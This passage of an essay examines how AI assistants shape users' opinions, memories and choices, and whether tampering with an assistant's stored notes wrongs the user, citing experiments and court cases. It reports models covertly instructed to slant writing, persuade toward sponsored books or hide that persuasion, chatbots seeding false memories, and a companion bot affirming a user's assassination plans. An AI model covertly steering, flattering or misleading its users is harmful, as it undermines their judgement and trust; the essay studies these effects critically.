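Much of the experimental evidence comes from writing tools. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is either good or bad for society.

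People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue its side. Their opinions moved less than their writing did. Afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, which psychologists would usually call small. People who finished quickly followed the assistant most, so haste explains some of the slant in the writing, but those who took four to six minutes followed it too. One weakness is that the researchers asked about people's earlier opinions only at the end, when the assistant had already influenced the answers.

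Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes a larger study in which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues fixed this. In one experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people with a slanted assistant moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's opinions did not change. In the other experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, and slanted suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale.

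The suggestions did more than supply arguments, since opinions moved less among participants who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing unaided. The roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions also moved. They probably had not agreed with the assistant all along, because in the 2023 experiment people who disagreed with it accepted fewer suggestions.

About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the slant beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference, perhaps because knowing that a source is biased doesn't tell you which of your thoughts came from it. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have one side's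 arguments fresher in mind. If Ruth's assistant finishes her sentence to the lender with "accept", she might later read it as evidence of what she wanted.

### False memories

Answers can also change what people remember. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video and answered questions about it, some of them misleading. People formed more false memories when the questioner was a generative chatbot that agreed with and reinforced their answers. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested 180 people with chatbots that slipped small falsehoods into the conversation. This also produced false memories and made people less confident about what they remembered correctly. Pictures can have a similar effect. In an MIT Media Lab experiment, people looked at images and later watched AI-generated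 videos made from altered versions of them. They had 2.05 times as many false recollections as people who saw the unaltered images again, and were more confident in those false recollections.

These results don't depend on the extended mind thesis. When an intruder plants a note in a memory store, philosophers can dispute whether he has altered the user's mind or only her property. But a false memory is in her head and would remain there if she deleted the assistant, so embedded theorists also have to say that her mind has been altered.

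It is less clear how far the findings apply to people's own lives. The 2025 experiment tested immediate recall of an article that didn't matter to the participants, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. People may be harder to mislead about their own finances. But by October Ruth has forgotten the fee, and she would check it by asking the assistant.

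### How often people accept wrong answers

People don't accept every answer an AI system gives them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on about 33% of the trials where the system's answer differed from theirs and on 0.3% of those where it matched. So they usually kept their own judgement, but they had formed it before they saw the system's, whereas Ruth asks her assistant before forming one.

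Shaw and Nave studied a situation closer to hers in three experiments with 1,372 people, summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Participants worked on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, and could consult an AI assistant. Their scores improved when its advice was good, but fell below those of people with no assistant when it was faulty. Consulting the assistant made people more confident even when it led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an answer with little scrutiny and letting it override one's own judgement. In ordinary offloading, by contrast, the tool supports a judgement that the person still makes.

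Most of these experiments tested a single session, and none gave people an assistant that remembered them from earlier sessions. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, provides the best evidence about a persistent assistant. In the study, 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received a summary of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a questionnaire, and a third's received no information about them. After the last session, the model suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants believed that their bonus partly depended on giving plausible answers.

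Memory made no significant difference to how many impossible suggestions people accepted. But people whose model had memory accepted, on average, about half a plausible suggestion more than the control group (0.17 standard deviations). This result is tentative because it came from an exploratory analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Accepting a plausible suggestion isn't a mistake in itself, but the result matters here because manipulative advice, such as "few borrowers repay early", is usually plausible.

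Familiarity seems to matter more than memory. As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the model, found it more competent and said they were more willing to take its advice. People whose model had memory and people whose model knew nothing about them also became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. That would matter to Ruth, since her sister Miriam might have asked about the fee. Akbulut and colleagues also discuss earlier studies of persuasion, which had mixed results. In one, messages that matched people's psychological profiles persuaded them more, while in another, tailoring political arguments had a small effect compared with the choice of model and how its developers had trained it.

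None of this rules out a larger effect over two years, and the model in the five-day study wasn't trying to steer anyone. No experiment has yet tested a persistent assistant that pursues a hidden aim with the same user for months.

### Delusions that form in conversation

The experiments treat the assistant as an outside influence on a person. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, thinks this view is incomplete. She starts from distributed cognition, the view that thinking can spread across people and tools. When such thinking goes wrong, she calls the result a "distributed delusion", meaning a false belief, memory or story about oneself that spans the person and the AI system. She uses "delusion" for everyday errors as well as clinical ones.

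Sometimes the assistant introduces the error. Osler imagines LLM-Otto, who asks his chatbot to remind him of his favourite places in New York. Its list includes a museum that doesn't exist, and he wanders round Manhattan looking for a place he "remembers". If the chatbot also generates a photograph of him there, he may come to recall a visit that never happened. Osler thinks LLM-Otto remembers by means of the chatbot, so his remembering itself has gone wrong and he hasn't merely picked up a false belief.

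In other cases the error is the user's own and the assistant sustains it. Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told Sarai, his companion on the Replika app, that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. Sarai helped him develop his plans, which a journal might partly have done, but Sarai also agreed with him, as a friend might. Osler points out that people rely on each other to confirm what is real, as when she hears a ringing noise and asks her partner whether he hears it too. A chatbot seems to offer the same confirmation, but it usually starts from the user's account.

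Heersmink and colleagues think people trust a chatbot more the more human it seems. They describe chatbots as "quasi-others", the philosopher Don Ihde's term for technologies that people relate to somewhat as they relate to a person. Chatbots are also agreeable. The Transmitter describes a study, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and often called the models "objective" or "fair". Osler expects developers to reduce flattery but doubts that this will solve the problem, because an assistant often knows about events in a user's family or workplace only from the user.

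Osler's account is good at explaining errors that nobody planted. Over many exchanges, the user says something slightly wrong, the assistant builds on it, and she builds on its answer. There may be no single false statement to blame, so looking for the moment the assistant misled her would miss the problem. Osler's account also suggests why correcting the user may not be enough. If Ruth realises she was wrong about a lender but her memory store still holds the mistake, the assistant's next answer may repeat it.

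An embedded theorist can accept all of this, though. Two people can talk each other into a conspiracy theory without sharing a mind, and a feedback loop between a person and a machine doesn't require a shared mind either. Osler says her practical conclusions hold even for readers who reject distributed cognition.

Osler's use of Chail's case also contains a tension. Sarai's agreement could make his beliefs feel more real because it seemed to come from someone else. Asking your partner whether he also hears a ringing noise is useful only because he has his own ears, and agreement from another part of your own mind would confirm nothing. Osler says that a chatbot can be both a tool for thinking and a seeming companion. This is possible, since a thing can be part of someone's thinking without seeming so to them. But the seeming companionship explains the special danger, and it looks like ordinary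 social influence. The distributed view adds more to the case of LLM-Otto, who uses the chatbot as his memory.

Chail's case is also weak evidence about what caused his actions. Doctors judged that he was suffering from psychosis, and nobody knows what he would have done with only a journal. Osler notes that people often don't act on their delusions, and she speculates that Sarai's agreement helped turn Chail's delusions into action.

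### The dieter and the takeaways

An assistant can also steer its user without waiting for a question. Clowes and colleagues imagine someone whose AI extender uses a detailed record of her past behaviour to predict what she wants. She decides to go on a diet and stop ordering takeaways, but the assistant keeps showing her special offers and pictures of a chicken dish she used to love, and then an unexpected pizza arrives. The assistant may adjust in time, but until then it makes it harder for her to become someone new. Clowes and colleagues connect this with Sylvie Delacroix and Michael Veale's worry that smart technologies can gradually coax people into matching their profiles.

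Nobody has tampered with anything, and the record is accurate, but it describes habits she is trying to change. Her cravings also arrive uninvited and reflect past habits, and nobody says that they manipulate her. Unlike a craving, though, the assistant can order a pizza. She can also reasonably expect it to change when she tells it about the diet, whereas she knows that her appetite won't.

In *What Role(s) Will GenAI Play in Human Memory?* (2026), Wilson, Goodge and colleagues warn that letting an AI system remember things unprompted may be a harmful kind of offloading. People may want it anyway, since participants in a study the paper cites preferred a memory assistant that acted unprompted over one they had to ask.

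The same technology can help people change. Clowes and colleagues discuss fitness trackers, which record what someone does so that she can set goals and change. The dieter's assistant could use its record of her takeaways to warn her about the evenings when she usually gives in. It helps her change if it serves her current plan rather than predicting from her past habits.

The assistant may also serve its provider. Clowes and colleagues observe that an easy-to-use device can hide what its makers want. In an earlier paper, Clowes imagined an Otto who relies on an app. An upgrade replaces his own list of favourite places with a general top ten, so the company's commercial policy determines where he goes. If a restaurant chain paid for the dieter's reminders, she couldn't easily tell them from reminders based on an outdated profile.

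### Sponsored answers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how a hidden commercial aim can affect what people choose. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better than the rest. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

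| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

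Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless it was instructed to persuade. The warning and labels didn't reduce its influence by a statistically significant amount, which is consistent with the autocomplete study, where warnings also failed. A label shows readers that someone paid for a book to appear, but not that the description of the book next to it is deliberately dull.

The models rarely lied outright. They added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and both tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than praise for the sponsored book did. Tailoring the pitch to the participant also predicted success. The link may not be causal, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. If it is, a sponsor's assistant could use two years of notes on a user to make its pitch more persuasive.

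Salvi and colleagues studied one cheap purchase in one session. People might be more careful about a loan, or they might trust a familiar assistant more.

### Three tests for when influence becomes a violation

A rule against manipulation has to distinguish these cases from ordinary advice. Three possible tests are whether the influence bypasses the user's reasoning, whether she would reject it if she saw how it worked, and whether it serves someone else's ends. The table applies these tests to three kinds of answer.

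| Test | Persuasive and accurate | Flattering | Sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses her reasoning | Only if she accepts it unchecked | Usually | Usually |
| She would reject it if she saw how it worked | Rarely | Depends on what she wants from the assistant | She may reject the steering but keep the product |
| Serves someone else's ends | Sometimes, harmlessly | If the provider profits from her coming back | Yes |

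An accurate answer can be very persuasive. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), people who discussed a misconception with an AI system believed it 12.2 points less strongly ten days later than people who had read a textbook, though the gap later shrank until it was no longer statistically reliable. A sensible rule would allow persuasion by accurate answers, but the bypass test forbids it when a user accepts every answer automatically, because her reasoning plays no part whatever the answer contains. This is another form of the endorsement dilemma, since the users whose assistants best fit the trust-and-glue conditions would constantly count as victims of manipulation.

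The bypass test works better if it asks whether the influence depends on the user not checking it. The tutor's argument would still hold up if the student checked it, but the flat description of a rival book would stop swaying a shopper who read a few pages. Flattery is like the description, because Ruth would see, if she thought about it, that praise for her caution is no reason to sign. The autocomplete results also look like a bypass by this standard, because people who were shown the same arguments openly in a list changed their opinions less. But the standard has a gap, because being aware of an influence isn't always enough to undo it. Some people knew about the slant and their opinions still shifted.

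The rejection test allows for differences between people. Someone who wants encouragement while learning to paint may be happy with a flattering assistant, but Ruth, who is deciding about a loan, would not be. The test also gives the right result for the dieter, who would turn off the takeaway offers if she could see that they were based on her old habits.

Telling people what happened and watching what they do is not a reliable way to apply the test. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their book or take a dollar instead, and asked again after revealing which books were sponsored. In the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points from about a third, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it gave it up. The others may still have minded the steering. They were deciding whether the book was worth more than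 a dollar, and someone can like a book and still resent how she came to choose it. The chatbot had also already given them reasons to want it.

That problem gets worse over time, because two years of praise for her financial instincts may have turned Ruth into someone who approves of the assistant's advice. Her earlier judgment is no more reliable as a standard, because she has learned things since.

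Under the interest test, whether an answer is manipulative depends on the provider's interests rather than on the user. The sponsored answer counts as manipulation even if the user never notices or regrets it. In its simple form the test covers far too much, because a provider profits from every good answer that keeps a customer, and a public health service that corrects a myth about vaccines has aims of its own. It also leaves out the dieter's case if nobody is paying to have the takeaways promoted.

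A narrower question is whether the answer would have been different without the other party's interest. If Ruth's assistant would have recommended the same loan with no sponsor, the payment didn't steer her, though she should still know about it. Someone with access to the system could check this by running her question again with the same notes and model but without the sponsor's instructions. Models' answers vary between runs, so the checker would need to compare many of them. The comparison would catch an answer that contains only true sentences but doesn't mention the fee. It doesn't require a theory of how Ruth reasons, and the result doesn't depend on her answer to a questionnaire.

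Flattery is harder to check this way because it may come from training rather than from an instruction that can be removed. The provider would need to train a second model without rewarding users' approval and compare the two. Even that wouldn't help the dieter, whose assistant may be giving the best answers it can from old information. So a workable rule would probably apply the interest test to providers and sponsors and the rejection test to everything else, and give the user an easy way to say that she has changed. The dieter can do so as soon as the pizza arrives, but Ruth would first have to suspect that something was wrong with the advice.

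## Whether interfering with an assistant wrongs the person or only damages property

Suppose Ruth finds out that someone edited her note about the loan. If she complains that they damaged her property, the provider can reply that the disk holding the note belongs to the provider and still works. Several philosophers and legal scholars think it could be accurate to say instead that someone assaulted her, though that sounds like an exaggeration.

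### The argument for extended assault

Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016), set out the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for her mental and other faculties is personal assault.
2. A device can be partly responsible for someone's mental faculties in this sense, if she has integrated it into her thinking in the right way.
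3. So intentionally damaging a device that someone has integrated in this way is plausibly personal assault.

Carter and Palermos base their first premise partly on an English ruling, *R v Chan-Fook*. The judge said that a victim's body includes his organs, nervous system and brain, and that bodily injury can therefore include injury to the parts "responsible for his mental and other faculties". Carter and Palermos read this phrase as identifying parts by their function, so that parts made of silicon could also count. But the judge was talking about parts of the body, and they replace "body" with "person" in their premise.

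A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions points out how much English law depends on the body. The three most serious of the five main offences against the person all require bodily harm, and wounding means breaking the skin. But the law already counts a recognised mental illness as bodily harm. If the edit had made Ruth ill, she might have a case without any new theory, but the injury would be in her head and not in the memory store.

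The second premise comes from the extended mind thesis, though Carter and Palermos replace the trust-and-glue conditions with a different test. The person and the device must affect each other continuously, through feedback loops, while she carries out the task. Carter and Palermos argue that such loops produce abilities that neither has alone, and that nobody can separate the inputs and outputs of one from those of the other. Working out a sum with pen and paper passes this test, and so does everyday use of a laptop. A shopping list and phone numbers saved on a SIM card fail because the information flows only one way. Otto passes only if he is constantly turning the pages of his notebook, checking and adding entries.

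This test gives no clear answer for Ruth. She and her assistant have exchanged questions and corrections for two years, which looks like a loop, but the note about the fee sat untouched from March to October, like a number on a SIM card. Palermos has since proposed a solution in his book *Cyborg Rights* (2025). According to Capriati's *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law* (2026), Palermos allows that Otto's entries may not be beliefs, but holds that Otto's whole process of storing and retrieving information extends into the notebook. On this view, the person who edited Ruth's note would have damaged her memory process, even if the note itself was not one of her beliefs.

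Carter and Palermos support their conclusion with the case of Neil Harbisson, a British artist born able to see only in shades of grey. He wears a device fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds. In 2004 he persuaded the UK Passport Agency to let him keep it on for his photograph by arguing that it was part of his body. In 2012 police officers at a demonstration thought he was filming them and tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos think that if the officers had damaged the device so that he heard the wrong colours, but left his body unharmed, it would be prejudice in favour of biology to call this mere property damage. Most people would probably agree, but the device is anchored in bone, so even someone who thinks a person ends at the skin has a reason to call it assault.

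Carter and Palermos's other case doesn't have this complication. A hacker's malware ruins two laptops. One is new, while the other belongs to someone who has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he works. They conclude that only the second owner is a victim of assault. But the hacker did the same thing to both laptops and probably knew nothing about either owner. It is hard to see how he could have intended to harm part of a person in one attack but not the other.

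### Pain, replacement and backups

An anonymous referee objected that harming people is a special kind of wrong partly because people feel pain, and they don't feel pain in a laptop. Carter and Palermos reply that pain is typical of assault but not essential to it, since a sexual crime against an unconscious victim is plainly an assault. This reply seems right, and it also applies to Ruth, who felt nothing when the note changed.

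They also consider the objection that devices are easy to replace and body parts are not. If that were the relevant difference, they say, then once artificial limbs worked as well as natural ones, cutting off someone's arm would count only as damage to property. So something replaceable can still be part of a person, though its loss may be less serious.

The objection about backups is harder to answer, because an owner who has copied everything to the cloud can make a new laptop behave like the old one within hours. Carter and Palermos predict that future devices will adapt physically to their users in ways that no backup can capture. They add that the user's brain adapts too, so recovering from the loss might require "technotherapy" as long and distressing as physiotherapy after an accident. They accept that for now we may be able to stop worrying about hardware. But a backup does not remove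 the problem, because someone can attack the online account or the backup itself. They conclude that companies holding such accounts may owe their users much more than anyone has assumed. This is the version of the argument that applies to Ruth, because her notes were online from the start.

They also mention people with dementia or brain damage who use their phones in place of memory and would have great difficulty living without them. They conclude that people should take the idea of extended assault seriously, but they don't recommend that courts adopt it.

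### Whether stored data are like thoughts

*Cyborg Rights* extends the argument to privacy. Palermos thinks someone getting into our phones should frighten us more than brain scanning does. In 2023 researchers combined brain scans with AI to work out roughly what people were thinking, but the method couldn't recover thoughts word for word and needed long sessions with a willing subject. Someone who gets into a phone can read detailed memories without the owner's cooperation.

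Capriati replies that it plainly doesn't frighten most people more, and takes this reaction as a reason to doubt that stored data and thoughts are the same kind of thing. Usefulness can't explain the difference, because a route recorded on a phone is more useful on a mountain at night than a confused memory of the path. Capriati suggests that we value our thoughts partly because they never fit perfectly into language, whereas we can move data between devices because it is already in words, pictures or sounds. He also asks whether we would accept the same legal consequences for altering someone's device as for manipulating their mind through torture.

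The point about language applies better to moods and half-formed ideas than to memory for facts. Inga's belief that the museum is on 53rd Street can be put into a short sentence as easily as Otto's entry can. Torture doesn't show that the inside of the head is special either. It is terrible mainly because of the suffering and domination, and both would be missing if a surgeon secretly changed one of Ruth's memories under anaesthetic. Capriati's claim that people currently react differently to the two kinds of intrusion is better supported, but those reactions could change as people rely more on stored memories.

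Under the doctrine of extended personality, a court can treat something closely connected with a person's body, such as her clothing, as part of her person. In *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds* (2026), the legal scholar Mala Chatterjee argues that the doctrine should also cover objects integrated with someone's thinking. She distinguishes two wrongs. Damaging such an object is a bodily violation, similar to battery or false imprisonment. Reading or using its contents without permission is an invasion of the mind, similar to coercion, compelled speech or self-incrimination. So the person who edited Ruth's note committed the first wrong, while a provider that showed her notes to someone else without permission would commit the second, even if it didn't change them.

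### Whether the word "assault" adds any protection

The most direct reply comes from Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*. It begins with the feedback test, which Ruiz Rivera thinks is open to the cognitive bloat objection in a way that earlier critics overlooked. The test also conflicts with the common assumption that some thinking takes place entirely in the brain. For example, a woman who does mental arithmetic while walking is in constant two-way contact with her legs and the pavement. If that kind of contact is what extends a system, it isn't obvious why her arithmetic should count as taking place only in her brain.

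A better account of extension might avoid both problems, so Ruiz Rivera also asks whether extended assault would be a useful idea even if minds do extend. He argues that the idea may only change our terms. Once we call the phone part of a person, damaging it counts as harming a person by definition, but the act is no worse than before. If the idea is instead meant to show that the act is worse than we thought, it assumes that people have a stronger moral right against assault than against property damage, an assumption he thinks is mistaken.

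Suppose Ruth kept the only copy of her notes on an old phone worth £20, and a man deliberately smashed it. The notes recorded two years of her decisions and reasons, but a court that considered only the phone's price would award her £20. This case seems to support Carter and Palermos, because calling the act an assault would direct attention to what she lost.

But suppose the man had instead burned the only letters Ruth had from her late mother, which she hadn't read for years. Nobody would say the letters were part of her mind, and they would sell for almost nothing. Yet burning them is much worse than lightly shoving her in a queue, even though the shove is an assault. How serious each act is depends on what the victim loses, and property rights can protect things that have no market price. On this point the example supports Ruiz Rivera.

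Carter and Palermos could answer that the two losses differ in kind, because losing the letters makes Ruth sad, while losing the notes leaves her unable to make decisions as she used to. That difference is real, but stealing a wheelchair also takes away an ability, and we can condemn the theft for that reason without deciding whether the wheelchair was part of its user.

Finally, Ruiz Rivera argues that the extended mind thesis is not a reliable basis for legal protections. One difficulty is that, in the case of the two laptops, neither the hacker nor a court could easily tell which owner had integrated his machine deeply enough for it to count as part of his mind. Ruiz Rivera concludes that the thesis is no better than its rivals for judging such cases.

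His dilemma is convincing about how wrong an act is, but a label can also have practical effects, such as determining which penalties are available. Ramachandran (2010), in *Assault and Battery on Property*, considers what the law would gain by calling an iPhone an "exobrain" instead of a very important piece of property. The new name might help people notice injuries they now undervalue, but it might also entrench a narrow idea of the body and of which injuries count. In the example above, a court used to looking for damage to exobrains might take Ruth's notes more seriously and her mother's letters less seriously.

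### Who may read the notes

A rule against damage doesn't cover someone who reads Ruth's notes without changing them. Palermos proposes a rule that would, under which only the person whose mind a resource extends should have access to its contents. Clowes and colleagues call this the "For My Eyes Only" principle and find a problem with it even where nobody shares the resource. They imagine an employee of a cloud company who wants to obey it. Most of the files on the company's servers are not part of anyone's mind. To find out which ones are, the employee would have to learn how often each owner consults a file, how easily she can reach it and whether she questions its contents. The company would therefore have to monitor its customers closely to identify the files it must not access.

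The obvious solution is to treat every personal file as private, whatever its role, and to enforce this with encryption. Clowes and colleagues also mention having a trusted third party look after people's data. Such measures avoid the surveillance only because the protection no longer depends on whether a file is part of a mind, so Ruth's shopping list gets the same protection as her reasons for refusing the loan.

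Removing names from the data doesn't fully protect users. Clowes and colleagues imagine a company, Mass Analytica, that anonymises its users' notes and then uses them to train a system that predicts which types of voter are easy to influence. Before an election, it uses the system on some of the same users. The company has kept its promise to anonymise the notes, but it has still used the contents of people's extended minds to manipulate them.

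For a persistent assistant, a strict owner-only rule would also need an exception for the model, which has to read the notes to answer from them. Letting other people read them is harder to justify. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in a separate case, OpenAI argues that the plaintiff agreed to terms saying that third parties might receive her prompts. If courts accept that argument, a provider could avoid an owner-only rule by adding a similar disclosure to its terms of use.

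### The recruiter and her biased tool

The extended mind thesis can also increase a user's responsibilities. When Janet, a recruiter, uses a biased AI tool, the thesis seems to make the tool's decisions her own. Clowes and colleagues compare her with Anna, an architect who uses design software. Nobody credits the software company for Anna's buildings, because she controls the process that leads to them. If Anna deserves credit for what she and her software do together, Janet would seem to deserve blame for the biased decisions she and her tool make.

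But Anna can tell whether a design is good by looking at it, whereas Janet's tool is fairly opaque and she may not know how it ranks people. Anna earns the credit through control and understanding, which we can assess without deciding where her mind ends. Whether something is inside the head doesn't settle responsibility either. If a brain tumour makes a gentle man violent, we blame him less, even though the tumour is inside his head. And Janet may deserve blame for a tool entirely outside her mind if she never checked whom it was rejecting.

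The developer is responsible under either view. Someone who secretly drugs a judge is responsible for the bad rulings that follow, even though the drug acts inside the judge's brain. Similarly, a company that sold Janet a biased tool would still be responsible for the bias after she had made the tool part of her mind.

A company might still try to use the extended mind thesis as a defence. If the assistant's reasoning is Ruth's reasoning, the company could say that the bad advice about the loan was her own mistake. This defence would work best against users who never check their assistant's answers, because they meet the condition of automatic endorsement.

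### What courts have decided

Carter and Palermos see *Riley v. California*, a 2014 decision of the US Supreme Court, as a step toward their view. Police may search the things within an arrested person's reach without a warrant. After a traffic stop, an officer used this rule to search David Riley's phone and found evidence that helped to convict him. The Court unanimously overturned the conviction and held that the rule doesn't cover searches of phones' contents. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". Carter and Palermos find some sympathy for extended cognition in this remark, but they acknowledge that Roberts doesn't adopt the theory and that the case doesn't make harming a phone an assault. The ruling concerns how much phones reveal about people's private lives.

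The Court went further in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had obtained location records from Google for phones near the scene. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains that the Court held 6–3 that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Justice Elena Kagan compared the records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on a company's servers. She also rejected the argument that people give up their privacy by letting a company hold such records. The Court did not decide whether the search was reasonable.

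The Court's reasoning could well cover Ruth's notes, which look a lot like a calendar, but the case was about location and the Court hasn't applied that reasoning to conversations with an AI assistant. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that it might extend to a person's search history and Amazon purchases. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have asked whether the government had searched someone's "papers or effects", a property-based test that would also have protected the records. Someone who thinks that only an extended mind can give cloud data strong protection has to explain why Gorsuch's approach isn't enough.

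Conversations with assistants have had less protection when people claimed they were confidential. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself, and federal agents with a warrant seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read them. The privilege for conversations with a lawyer didn't apply, because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it might disclose their data. The protection for work done to prepare a case didn't apply either, because Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked him to prepare the reports.

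Judge Jed Rakoff also considered whether the documents were like private notes a client makes before seeing his lawyer. He decided they weren't, because Heppner had first shared "the equivalent of his notes with a third-party, Claude". This reasoning is nearly the opposite of the extended mind thesis. If Claude had been part of Heppner's mind, he wouldn't have shared anything by using it, at least until Anthropic's staff looked. On Chatterjee's theory, using the documents against him might resemble forcing him to incriminate himself. Rakoff's opinion doesn't discuss that theory.

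Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists questions the ruling leaves open, including what would happen if a lawyer had told the client to use the AI tool, if the tool weren't public, or if the provider had a different privacy policy. It also describes a contrasting decision from a federal court in Michigan about someone who used ChatGPT while representing themselves. Rakoff cited a January 2026 order in a copyright case against OpenAI, under which users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclose to the company. That fits poorly with what the Supreme Court said in *Chatrie* five months later, though *Chatrie* limits what the police can do without a warrant and doesn't create a privilege.

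These disputes are likely to become more common. Racovsky (2026) reports in *ChatGPT como testigo* that *The Washington Post* found at least 12 American cases over two years that used chatbot histories as evidence. Experts told the newspaper that the histories reveal thoughts and intentions with unprecedented clarity, which is why prosecutors want them and also a reason to protect them.

Laws that mention the mind don't clearly cover an assistant's notes. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity", but doesn't define where a mind ends. A 2024 California law protects "neural data", defined as information from measuring the nervous system, so it doesn't cover notes an assistant makes from a conversation. Neither these laws nor the court decisions rest on the extended mind thesis. The courts that protected people's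 data relied on privacy or property, and Rakoff asked whether Heppner had a confidential relationship with a lawyer.

### Strong duties without an extended mind

An embedded theorist can therefore ask whether the law needs the thesis at all. Levy (2011) argues that our mental lives are at least deeply embedded in the world around us, and that this is enough to remove the moral distinction between interfering inside the head and outside it. If so, changing Ruth's note could be as wrong as changing her memory, even if the note is only a tool. *Overcoming Deadlock* (2019) argues instead that there are ethical as well as scientific reasons to prefer the extended account. But a theory could lead us to protect people better without being true, and legislators can provide the protection without adopting the theory.

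Suppose the law required providers to keep users' notes accurate and secure, tell users about changes and limit who can read the notes, and banned outsiders from altering them. The table compares these duties with a law of extended assault, on the assumption that Ruth's assistant is part of her mind.

| What happens | Extended assault | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger deliberately edits a note | Assault | Breach of the ban on outsiders |
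| The provider loses her notes through carelessness | No assault, because nobody intended harm | Breach |
| Someone edits a note and restores it before she uses it | Probably assault | Breach, if the law doesn't require her to prove a loss |
| The terms of use permit the provider to rewrite notes | Unclear, since she may have consented | Breach, if users can't sign the duty away |
| Police with a warrant read her notes | Perhaps comparable to reading her mind | Permitted |

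The second row shows a significant advantage of the duties. Carter and Palermos's argument covers only intentional harm, but a careless provider could destroy far more notes than a malicious intruder could. The next two rows show that the wording of the duties matters. A weak version that compensated users only for financial losses and let providers opt out through their terms would leave Ruth much worse off than a law of assault would.

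Rakoff quotes the view that privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties of loyalty and can face discipline. He says no such relationship could exist between a user and Claude. But legislators could impose similar duties on the company that runs the assistant, much as they do on people who manage other people's money.

The last row is the only one where the extended mind thesis would clearly offer more protection. If Ruth's notes are her thoughts, a warrant may not be enough to justify reading them. But the same reasoning would protect the notebook of someone planning a murder if he relied on it heavily enough, and few people would accept that. Anyone who wants to keep investigators out of conversations about subjects such as health or legal trouble can argue for a privilege that covers them.

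Duties of care don't change who owns the assistant. Stronge (2026), in *The ethics of extension*, quotes Chalmers's remark that if the extended mind thesis is right, stealing a phone is "more akin to assault" than to theft. He then asks what it means to pay a company monthly rent for access to part of one's own mind, and to find advertisements there. Stronge wants publicly funded or cooperatively owned alternatives, and AI systems that run locally under their users' control. One of his precedents is the public ownership of water, electricity and transport. People support that because everyone depends on these services, and they don't need to think of the services as parts of their bodies. An embedded theorist could support public or cooperative assistants for the same reason. Dependence would also be easier to prove in court. Ruth could show hers fairly easily by producing two years of questions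 to her assistant, but to prove that her notes were part of her mind, she would need the judge to take sides in a dispute that philosophers have not settled since 1998.
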